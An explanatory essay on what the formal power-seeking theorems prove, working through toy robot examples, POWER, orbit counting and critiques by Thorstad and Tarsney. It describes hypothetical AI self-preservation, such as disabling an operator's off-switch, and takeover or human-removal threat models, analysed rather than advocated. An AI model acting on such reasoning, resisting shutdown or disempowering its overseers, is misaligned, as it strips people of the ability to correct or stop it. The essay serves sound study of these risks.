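# Do formal power-seeking theorems imply removing other agents, or only avoiding shutdown?

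## What are the power-seeking theorems about, and what is in dispute?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent behaves when it pursues its goal as well as possible. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that, under stated conditions, the best course of action for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often cite these results to support a larger claim, that advanced AI systems would tend to take power away from people or eliminate them. The dispute is over how much of that larger claim the mathematics supports.

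The theorems build on an older idea called instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake). If the thesis holds, an observer can predict some of what an agent will do to reach its final goals without knowing what they are.

### The informal thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. The running example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), is a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so a future in which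 it is off scores very low by its own goal, and it acts to prevent that future. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a named thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He also attached reservations that later citations tend to omit. An agent competing with others of similar strength may find further acquisition not worthwhile. If an agent cannot rule out powerful rivals, there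 are also strategic considerations that he said nobody yet fully understood and that might qualify his examples in important ways.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, and that later writers made it the umbrella term for the items on the two papers' lists. The grouping is natural enough, since an agent has more power to pursue its goals, whatever they are, if it still exists, owns a lot and knows a lot.

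The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that Bostrom's formulation also conflates two claims. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue those means. Thorstad is sure that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that even the second claim is too weak to support the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. That argument requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

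### Why researchers wanted a proof

Turner and his co-authors presented their theory as a way to clarify a stalled discussion. Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had hypothesized that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power. Skeptics, for whom Turner and his co-authors cite Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador among others, suspected that people who worry about this are reading human ambition into machines. A proof can help because the mathematics of optimal action contains no human psychology, so any tendency to seek power that appears in it must come from the structure of the agent's situation. Thorstad gives a less flattering but compatible history, in which theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

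But a theorem holds only for the model in which it is proved. Tarsney points out that the existing theorems make fairly specific assumptions about the form of the agent's goals and substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of both goals and situations, so a result that narrows either gives it only partial support.

### States, actions and rewards

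Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads, with a single agent choosing every action.

Suppose a robot is in a hall with two exits. One leads to its off switch, and taking that exit turns the robot off permanently. The other is a one-way door into a workshop, which connects to a storeroom. The robot cannot stay in the hall, but it can stay in the workshop or the storeroom indefinitely, or move back and forth between them. This world has four states: hall, workshop, storeroom and off. The last three are end states, meaning states in which the agent can stay forever, and off is the only one the agent cannot leave.

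The robot's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose the hall gets 0, the workshop 0.1, the storeroom 1 and the off state 0.6. The off state gets a number because the reward function ranks states of the world, including the one in which the robot is off, even though a robot that is off gains nothing in the everyday sense. In the model, the robot keeps collecting that state's reward at every step.

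A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. To add up rewards over an endless future, the model needs a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's.

The discount rate can determine whether the optimal policy avoids shutdown, even when the goal and the building stay the same. At γ = 0.9, going through the workshop to the storeroom and staying there is worth 0.09 + 8.1 = 8.19, while the off switch is worth 5.4, so the optimal policy heads for the storeroom. At γ = 0.5, the storeroom route is worth 0.55 and the off switch 0.6. The robot now does best to switch itself off because the storeroom is one step further away than the switch. Anyone stating a result about optimal policies therefore has to specify which discount rates it covers.

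### POWER

Turner and colleagues needed a measure of how much an agent can do from a given state, whatever its goal happens to be. They call their measure POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word. In words, it is the normalised optimal value that an agent can expect from a state, averaged over many possible goals. As a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best policy for R earns starting from s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that first reward. A reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ / (1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ rescales that total to 1,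 which puts POWER on the same scale as the reward of a single step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the off state, the robot can only collect R(off) forever. Subtracting the first step's reward and rescaling leaves R(off), which averages 1/2. From the workshop, the best policy settles in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, so the same calculation leaves the larger of two random draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one averages 2/3. The workshop therefore has a POWER of 2/3 and the off state 1/2, at every discount rate.

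Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, not zero, because POWER includes the reward an agent would get without any choice. With rewards of this kind, that is 1/2 on average, and the workshop's extra 1/6 comes from being able to choose. Having more places to stay raises POWER further. An agent that can step directly into any of nine rooms and remain there has a POWER of 9/10. An option adds less if the agent can't stay there. If the robot could only visit the storeroom and had to come straight back, the workshop's POWER at γ = 0.9 would be about 0.59.

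Turner and his co-authors say an action "seeks power" compared with an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER as the alternative does. In the hall, going through the workshop door seeks power compared with taking the exit to the switch. Under this definition, the robot need not want power or plan to get it.

The measure depends on which goals go into the average. As the paper acknowledges, the off state would have the most POWER if every goal in the distribution rewarded only that state. The paper therefore states its results for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense. This means that if you take a reward function and consider every version made by reassigning its rewards among the states, at least half of those versions favour the option in question (ties aside). This result counts possible goals and does not give the probability that a system someone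 actually builds will have one of them.

### Power to and power over

The word "power" has at least two meanings in English, and the dispute over the theorems depends partly on the difference between them. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) uses the Oxford English Dictionary's entries to distinguish the ability to do or effect something, which social theorists call "power-to", from control or command over others, or "power-over". A castaway alone on a fertile island may have a good deal of power-to but can have no power-over.

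POWER measures power-to. Turner and colleagues adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their examples, money gives a person power because it helps with many ends, and a physically restrained person has little power. The formula includes one agent's options and rewards, but not what other agents can do or want. When the robot goes through the workshop door, its prospects improve by 1/6 compared with the off state, and nobody is worse off because the example has no other agents.

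Power-over and power-to can be linked. If a technician in the hall controlled the workshop door, then control over the technician would give the robot more places to go, so power-over would be a route to power-to. But that link would come from the fact about the door, not from the definition of POWER. This is easy to miss because the word "power" is used for both. In their introduction, Turner and his co-authors mention the worry that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans, but they claim to prove a tendency to seek power "over the environment".

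### Three claims that often travel together

Arguments about AI and power draw on three claims that differ greatly in what they imply for other people. *Shutdown avoidance* is the claim that the agent acts to stay out of the off state. *Disempowerment* is the claim that it takes away others' ability to get what they want or prevent what they do not want, such as their ability to interfere with it or compete for resources, though they may remain alive. *Removal* is the claim that the agent ends their existence or their presence in its environment.

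Suppose the technician now holds a remote control that turns the robot off. The robot might avoid shutdown by working so well that she never wants to press the button, in which case she loses nothing. It might roll out of range, so that she can no longer turn it off. This disempowers her, but only narrowly, because the rest of her life is unchanged. It might also take the remote and lock her out of the building, or kill her. Each harsher course needs a further reason: that she would otherwise interfere, that gentler methods are less reliable or use more resources, and that she is of no use to the robot alive.

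Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, moves from avoiding shutdown to removing another agent in a few sentences. The chess robot wants to avoid being unplugged. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it acquires the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", and since its goal gives no negative weight to murder, it becomes a killer. The argument depends heavily on that belief and on the unstated assumption that killing beats the other ways of stopping someone. The same essay lists ways a system might get resources that others hold, ranging from trade, which normally leaves the other party with something they wanted, to murder.

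Bostrom is more guarded. He writes in his conclusion that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. But he allows that such an agent may sometimes do best by promoting human welfare. It would destroy people when it expected to get more decimals that way than from continued cooperation, and the instrumental convergence thesis alone does not establish when that is the case.

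Readers of lead author Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), can easily take its theorems as support for its forecasts, because the two appear within a few pages of each other. The theorems concern staying alive and keeping options open. In the introduction, Turner also discusses agents that compete with humans for resources, and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He puts the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at roughly 70 per cent. He labels the takeover claim a prediction, and says that the thesis does not lay out the full case for the 70 per cent figure.

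Tarsney distinguishes several routes from power-seeking to catastrophe. The loss of human control might itself be a catastrophe, even if everyone survives. A powerful agent might also destroy people as a by-product of pursuing its final goal, for example by converting all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or it might wipe out or enslave people to secure its power. All of these routes assume an agent with superhuman capabilities. The overall argument also requires that developers cannot be confident they have trained out the tendency to seek power before they release the system. Tarsney tries to defend only one of the argument's premises, that power is useful for most goals, and defends it only in part.

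The robot in the hall has a switch to avoid and rooms to choose from, so a theorem about a robot like that can clearly cover shutdown. The model includes the technician, her remote control and her life only if someone adds them, and the results then depend on how they are modelled. Which of the three claims does the mathematics support?

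## What exactly is proved about shutdown?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* does not model the technician. Its main result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. If such an agent can reach at least one end state besides the off state, then for most reward functions it has an optimal policy that ends up in a state other than off. Turner and colleagues prove this by comparing sets of possible futures, and they introduce the reward functions only at the last step.

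### A future as a list of visits

Each policy produces a future, and the paper describes that future by the discounted time the agent spends in each state. The technical name is a visit distribution:

f(π, s, γ) = E[ e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s is the starting state, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The symbol e(s₁) is a list with a 1 in the entry for s₁ and a 0 in every other entry. A visit to a state at step t therefore adds γᵗ to that state's entry. E averages over any chance events in the environment.

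With γ at 0.9, if the robot in the hall heads for the switch, its list has a 1 for the hall and a 9 for the off state, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on add up to 9. If it settles in the workshop instead, the workshop gets the 9. If it walks on to the storeroom, the hall gets 1, the workshop 0.9 and the storeroom 8.1. A future's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. With the robot's original rewards, the last list gives 8.19, as before.

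F(s) is the set of all the lists available from a state s. It depends on the building's layout and the discount rate, but not on the robot's goal, so we can compare the lists available behind two doors before specifying that goal.

### When one set contains a copy of another

A set of futures X contains a copy of a set X′ if you can turn X′ into a subset of X by swapping states in pairs and leaving the rest alone. In symbols, φ·X′ ⊆ X, where φ is the relabelling that makes the swaps.

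If the robot takes the exit to the switch, it has only one possible future, in which it is in the hall once and then off forever. Swapping "off" with "workshop" turns this into a future in which it is in the hall once and then in the workshop forever. The robot can have that future by going through the workshop door, so the workshop's set of futures contains a copy of the switch's set. The switch's set can't contain a copy of the workshop's set, because the workshop door leads to several futures and no relabelling can fit them all into a set of one.

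By Proposition 6.6 in the paper, if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most ways of distributing rewards over the states, at every discount rate. The copy need only include the futures that are strictly best for some goal. For example, the workshop's POWER is 2/3, while the off state's is 1/2.

### Counting votes

Turner and colleagues get from futures to goals by reassigning a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. They call the set of these versions an orbit, and "most" means most members of the orbit. The robot's building has four states, and its reward function gives each a different number (0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1), so the orbit has 24 members. Each member counts once toward the door that is optimal under it.

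Switching off is never optimal for a majority of the 24 reward functions. With γ at 0.5, going through the workshop door is optimal for 14 of them and switching off for 10, including the original reward function, because the robot discounts future reward so heavily. At 0.9 the split is 16 to 8. At 0.05 it is 12 to 12, because the best choice then depends almost entirely on whether the workshop or the off state has the higher reward.

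This follows from swapping the rewards of "off" and "workshop". If the switch is better than the workshop door under some reward function, then after the swap the robot can get by staying in the workshop what it used to get by being off. The door is therefore worth at least as much as the switch was. The switch is now worth what staying in the workshop used to be worth, which was less than the switch's old value, so the new reward function favours the door. Swapping again restores the original, so each reward function that favours the switch is paired with a different one that favours the door. At least as many reward functions must therefore favour the door as favour the switch. For example, the original rewards favour the switch at a discount rate of 0.5, but giving the workshop 0.6 and the off state 0.1 reverses the choice.

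A claim about "most" reward functions holds if no orbit has a majority against it. The paper applies the same test to probability distributions over reward functions, so the result also covers an observer who is unsure which one the agent has. An earlier version of the work relied on the narrower assumption that the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution. The orbit test does not need that assumption, but it gives every member of an orbit equal weight. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others.

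### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 turns the argument into a general rule. Let F(s | a) be the futures open to an agent that takes action a in state s, and suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). The proposition then has two parts, both of which hold at every discount rate:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then E[POWER after a] ≥ E[POWER after a′] for most distributions over reward functions.
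- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions in s, then P(a is optimal) ≥ P(a′ is optimal) for most distributions over reward functions.

For a single known goal, P is either 1 or 0. If a offers an extra future that is strictly best for some goal, the reverse inequalities cannot also hold for most distributions. The storeroom provides such a future in the robot's building, so the workshop door has an advantage there, not just a guaranteed tie.

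The condition in the second part amounts to requiring that the hall's exits lead to separate places. To see why the proof needs this, suppose the hall had a third exit, straight into the storeroom. Every goal that ranks the storeroom above the workshop would then be better served by the new exit than by going through the workshop. If rewards are independent and uniform, the workshop door, the storeroom door and the switch are each optimal for a third of goals. The workshop still gives access to two rooms and has more POWER than the off state, but going there is no longer optimal more often than switching off.

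### Far-sighted agents and end states

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions whose futures match step for step. Such matches are rare in a large environment, where one room may be three steps away and another thirty. Theorem 6.13 doesn't require them because it concerns an agent that ranks policies by their average reward per step over an endless future, so any finite number of steps at the beginning makes no difference to the ranking.

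For such an agent, all that counts about a policy is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The paper calls this a recurrent state distribution, and obtains it from the visit distribution:

d = limit of (1 − γ) × f(π, s, γ) as γ approaches 1

If a policy ends with the robot in the storeroom, its d is 1 for the storeroom and 0 elsewhere, however long the robot took to get there. If the policy keeps the robot moving back and forth between the two rooms, its d is 1/2 for each room.

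Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run distributions, all reachable from s. Suppose D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that the remaining long-run distributions, at least those that are strictly best for some goal, share no states with D or D′. Theorem 6.13 then states:

P(an average-optimal policy ends up in D) ≥ P(one ends up in D′), for most distributions over reward functions

In words, far-sighted agents tend towards the larger set of places to end up.

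Shutdown follows as a special case. Let D′ contain only the off state and let D contain every other long-run distribution. If there is one other reachable end state, swapping it with "off" gives the copy that the theorem requires, and nothing remains outside the two sets to break the other condition. This is Corollary 6.14. For any single end state x, provided the agent can also reach another one:

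P(ends up anywhere except x) ≥ P(ends up in x), for most distributions over reward functions

If there is a third end state, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

The corollary applies to any end state x, including the storeroom. The only fact about shutdown it uses is that the agent stays there, not that the agent loses the ability to act. An average-optimal robot with enough rooms to choose from tends not to end up in any particular one. Likewise, the robot tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is one end state among many.

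### How large the majority is

The corollary guarantees only that avoiding the off state does at least as well as choosing it. In simple cases one can calculate the exact share. Suppose an agent can settle in the off state or in any of n other end states, and that each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises average reward goes to the end state with the highest reward and stays there. Moving between several of them would give it an average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest. Each of the n + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

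P(shutdown is best) = 1 / (n + 1)

With n = 3, shutdown is best for a quarter of goals, and the agent avoids it for the other three quarters. With n = 99, shutdown is best for 1 per cent of goals, and the agent avoids it for the other 99 per cent. In the robot's original building, n = 2, so shutdown is best for a third of goals, or 8 of the 24 votes.

The fraction is 1/(n + 1) even if rewards cluster near zero or near one, because only their order matters. The general theorem gives a weaker figure because its proof uses just one swap, between "off" and one other end state, which shows only that shutdown is not favored by a majority of reward functions. Turner and colleagues leave open how much stronger the tendency becomes when many different swaps are available. A later chapter of Turner's dissertation gives lower bounds that rise with the amount of power at stake.

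These figures depend on the agent's patience, measured by its discount rate γ. For any one goal, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is high enough, and that policy also maximises average reward. The threshold differs from goal to goal, and no γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. With its original rewards, the robot chooses the storeroom once γ exceeds about 0.56. If the off state is worth 0.99, γ has to exceed about 0.989.

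Distance has a similar effect. For example, a door might lead to 99 rooms through a ten-step corridor that offers no choices. If rewards are uniform, an agent at the far end, one step from every room, has a POWER of 0.99. At the near end, with γ at 0.9, its POWER is about 0.67. The walk does not matter to an agent that maximises average reward, which is why the strongest results about shutdown are about such agents.

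### Pac-Man

The paper illustrates the theorem with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts try to catch it. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with a reward function, which can assign any numbers to game states. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters an end state that displays the final position. Suppose one move leads straight into a ghost and another does not. Being caught leads to one end state, whereas surviving keeps many others reachable. For most reward functions, an average-optimal player therefore avoids being caught on that move.

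This result shows less than a drive to survive, because it concerns keeping many end states available, whether or not the player is alive in them. If the game-over screen shows the final position, each way of dying is a separate end state, and some of the end states that survival keeps available are later deaths. A goal may give its highest reward to one of those deaths, and then the optimal player stays alive now in order to be caught somewhere else later.

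The example also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The robot's building has a single off state. Suppose a more detailed model recorded the robot's exact position when its power failed, and so had 99 off states and three rooms in which the robot could stay switched on. If the robot can reach all of them and their rewards are independent, some form of being off is best for 99 goals in 102, or about 97 per cent, so the same mathematics now favours shutdown. The claim about shutdown therefore requires an environment in which the agent has more possible end states if it stays on. Turner and colleagues argue that the required symmetries exist in many environments in which something can shut down or destroy the agent. That is plausible for a system that could do many different things, but it is a judgement about which models describe the world well,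 and the theorem takes the model as given.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER measures how well an agent can do on average across goals. The action leading to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals, so these results are not true by definition. An appendix to the paper shows this with a small example that is easy to restate in terms of the robot's building.

In a variant without the off switch, the second exit from the hall leads to a porch. The robot can stay on the porch forever or walk into the workshop and then the storeroom, but it can't return to the porch once it leaves. The other exit still leads directly to the workshop. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ is just below 1.

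From the porch the robot has three places to settle, so its POWER is close to 3/4, the average of the largest of three randomly drawn rewards. From the workshop it has two, and its POWER is 2/3. Going to the porch therefore seeks POWER, but it is optimal only for the third of goals that give the porch the highest reward. For the other two thirds, the best place is the workshop or the storeroom, and the robot gets there a step sooner by the direct exit. Passing through the porch on the way to another place is never optimal, because whenever the porch's reward is high enough to justify the delay, staying there is better still.

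The example works because POWER is measured from the porch, while optimality depends on the best route from the hall. The porch's POWER reflects everything the robot could do from there, including reaching rooms that it could have reached more quickly by the other exit. Access to those rooms raises the porch's POWER without giving the robot a reason to go to the porch.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because the porch's futures contain no copy of the workshop's. Settling in the workshop could correspond only to settling on the porch, so the relabelling would have to swap those two. But then "workshop, followed by storeroom" becomes "porch, followed by storeroom", and the match fails because no door connects the porch to the storeroom. This doesn't matter for an agent that maximises average reward, since one lost step doesn't change its average, and the porch exit is then among its optimal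 choices whatever its goal. So the link between POWER and optimal behaviour is proved but has exceptions, and showing that an action would give an agent more power does not by itself show that the action is optimal for most goals.

### The remaining conditions

The model assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent observes only part of the situation, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they outperform people. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but the 2021 proofs do not cover these cases. Turner's later work relaxes the assumption of optimality.

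The model also assigns rewards to states, so it can represent a goal such as "finish the job without deceiving anyone" only if the states record what the agent did along the way. Adding these records increases the number of states, which changes both the orbits and the count.

The theorem also requires the copies to be exact. Suppose the workshop floor is unsound, and one time in a hundred the robot falls through it on arrival and stays in the cellar for good. The door's outcome is now random while the switch's is certain, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. The robot's prospects have barely changed, and the door is still the better choice for most goals if rewards are independent and uniform. But the theorem no longer applies, so this has to be calculated directly. The paper notes that irregular randomness of this kind makes its conditions hard to meet, and leaves sets that are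 "almost similar" to future work.

Avoiding deactivation need not involve resisting anyone. Turner reports in his dissertation that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and adds that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. But in the robot's building, avoiding deactivation means walking through a different door, and nobody is trying to turn the robot off. To model resistance, one would add a state in which the technician reaches for her remote control, and actions that stop her. If those actions kept enough end states open, Corollary 6.14 would imply that optimal policies tend not to let her press the button. It would not imply that they tend to lock her out rather than roll out of range, as long as both left the robot with the same places to end up.

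## Do the theorems say anything about other agents?

No theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* refers to a second agent. The claims about other agents appear in the discussion section, where Turner and colleagues imagine an intelligent agent whose designers are initially in control and could deactivate it if it misbehaved. They warn that this safeguard might fail, because agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". They then extrapolate, conjecturing that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

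Later in the same section they acknowledge that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. They conclude that seeking control over the environment will often involve resisting shutdown, and only "perhaps" monopolizing resources. The paper therefore presents the claim that AI would disempower people as a conjecture and does not prove it.

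The earlier experiments they mention don't test the conjecture. These use a different measure, empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach. Game-playing agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved as adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. In both cases the researchers made the human's power part of the agent's goal, whereas the conjecture is about agents whose goals have nothing to do with anyone else's power.

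Proving it would also take concepts that the 2021 model lacks. The technician can appear in that model only as part of the robot's surroundings, as an automatic door would. She has no reward function, so no outcome counts as a loss to her. The model also has no resources, except as access to more states. Suppose the robot can settle only in the workshop, and the technician has the key to the storeroom. If rewards are independent and uniform, getting into the storeroom raises the robot's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, whether the robot copies her key or steals it.

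### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner had already made a broader conjecture in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a February 2020 blog post under the pen name TurnTrout (TurnTrout 2020): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He calls a reward function aligned if all its optimal policies for a sufficiently far-sighted agent do what people want. A catastrophe, in his sense, destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants, which amounts to severe disempowerment and doesn't require anyone to die. He thinks most human catastrophes would destroy that ability for many kinds of agent at once, as an asteroid strike would.

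Turner's argument in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* uses two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but they still compete, just as two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible would. Most of the goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant will keep Ogre from using them. Ogre could achieve more if Giant weren't there, so Ogre can gain power by dethroning Giant. Turner adds that most agents aren't pure power maximisers, but that they usually compete for resources in the same way.

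The example assumes competition, which a proof would have to establish. It also doesn't distinguish removing an agent from disempowering it. "If Giant weren't there" describes a world without Giant, but a dethroned Giant is still alive. Whether Ogre would be better off with Giant gone or dethroned depends on whether a defeated Giant would still be dangerous and whether it could be useful, which the example doesn't specify.

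The conjecture has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading is that when a non-malicious goal has a catastrophic optimal policy, this is usually because the policy seeks power. The stronger reading is that most unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies. Turner's explanation of "tend to have" fits the weaker reading, since it concerns where the incentive for catastrophe comes from. He also allows exceptions, such as an unaligned goal that an agent serves best by doing nothing. But only the stronger reading predicts that an AI with a typical unaligned goal would disempower people. Turner offers intuitive support rather than a proof, and a commenter who summarised the post called the conjecture informal "right now".

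### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that the theorems support a different premise from the one that the case for AI catastrophe needs. He separates two claims that he finds conflated in Bostrom's thesis, "goal realization" (certain means would help with many goals) and "goal pursuit" (many agents would be likely to pursue those means). The case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", that these agents would pursue those means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because their theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance is an answer to a skeptic who says that people could simply turn off AI systems that tried to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that the systems would try.

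In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), he extends the charge to two follow-up papers, one by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli and the other by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. He writes that all three papers establish goal pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for achieving power. That is fair if "power" means power over people. In the technical sense, Turner and colleagues do prove a tendency to seek POWER. Thorstad's 2026 paper deals with this by pointing out that POWER only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. (He also doubts that the threat would survive simple technical fixes, and that counts of possible goals reveal much about actual agents.)

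Thorstad is right that the conjecture about other agents doesn't follow from the theorems. But he describes the shutdown result too narrowly, as a claim about agents already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. The count in Corollary 6.14 covers the versions of any reward function, so the result applies even to a robot built to tidy a storeroom. A defender of the theorems can therefore start from shutdown avoidance alone, without assuming that the agent has a harmful goal.

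### If people hold the switch

When people hold the switch, preventing them from using it already takes a power away from them. If the technician wants the robot off and the robot disables her remote control, she can no longer prevent something she doesn't want. This disempowers her even if the robot has no use for anything she owns. If the machine ran a city's water supply, the ability to turn it off might be one of its operators' most important powers.

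This reply works only if the robot avoids shutdown by disabling her control, not by working so well that she never wants to use it. Even then, what she loses depends on what the robot does next. If it goes on tidying the storeroom, she has lost control of one machine. She can't use the control to stop the robot if it does something terrible, but the argument then needs a premise about what the robot pursues, which is what Thorstad asked for.

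The reply reaches further if anyone might switch the robot off, because the robot then has a reason to deal with everyone. How strong that reason is depends on its patience. Suppose the storeroom earns the robot 1 per step and the off state earns 0, and at every step in the storeroom there is a chance p that somebody switches it off for good. If we rescale total reward so that earning 1 forever counts as 1, then

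value of living with the risk = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Alternatively, the robot could first spend k steps removing the risk completely. If it earns nothing during those steps and nobody can switch it off in the meantime, then

value of removing the risk = γᵏ

With γ at 0.99 and p at one in a thousand, living with the risk is worth about 0.91, and the robot does better by removing it if that takes nine steps or fewer. If p is one in a million, removing the risk isn't worth even one step. A more patient robot, with γ at 0.9999, would take up to 99 steps to remove the same one-in-a-million risk.

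The reply is strongest for an agent that maximises average reward. A constant risk of shutdown, however small, makes shutdown certain eventually, so living with the risk earns the same long-run average as being off. Such an agent would therefore spend any finite number of steps to deal with the last person who might interfere.

But this depends on the robot being able to make itself perfectly safe. If some constant risk remains whatever the robot does, perhaps because a part might fail, then every policy ends in the off state and earns the same average reward. Corollary 6.14 then doesn't apply, because it requires a second end state. Even when the robot can remove the risk, the calculation counts only the steps this takes, so moving out of everyone's reach is as good as overpowering everyone if it takes equally long and is equally safe.

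### The missing premises

An argument from shutdown avoidance to the disempowerment of humanity, and then to its removal, needs further premises:

- Other agents can interfere with the agent, and would.
- The agent has no cheaper way to stop them.
- The agent is able to carry out the harsher course.
- The agent wants what the others hold.
- Their continued existence matters too little to its goal.

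The theorems don't settle whether an agent gains by interfering with others, because that depends on how the model is built. If the technician doesn't care whether the robot is running, or can't reach it, acting against her makes the robot no safer. Later simulations of a human agent and an AI agent sharing a small world bear on the related question of whether the two get in each other's way even if neither means to.

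An argument that an agent would remove people needs the premise about difficulty twice. The agent must have reason to disempower people rather than satisfy or avoid them, and then reason to kill them rather than only disempower them. The strongest shutdown results can't be used to rank these methods by difficulty, because they concern agents that ignore any finite delay. For agents that discount the future, difficulty matters, and compromise may be the better option. A commenter on the blog post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that a violent takeover may not be worthwhile even when it is easy, because its advantage over compromise can shrink as takeover becomes easier.

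An optimal policy uses whatever route to a better outcome exists in the model, however hard it would be to find, so results about optimal policies don't show what a real agent could do. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem in an appendix with a lottery. Some policy has the reader choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which depends on the best policies the agent knows. In their example, one branch leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second branch, while a realistic learner has more of the revised kind in the first. A plan for overpowering everyone on Earth might also exist without any agent being able to find it.

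*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the agent's trade-offs become more complicated. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion in his formal account, finding that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

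If the agent wants what others hold, it has a reason to disempower people who never threaten to switch it off. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad summarises, comes closer to supporting this premise than the shutdown theorems do, because it represents resources explicitly. In their model, an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximise the total utility it gets from them. Roughly, it is willing to drain a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and it strictly prefers to drain a region if it expects to get more utility by using the resources elsewhere. A later extension of POWER to games with several players addresses the separate question of whether one agent's gain has to be another's loss.

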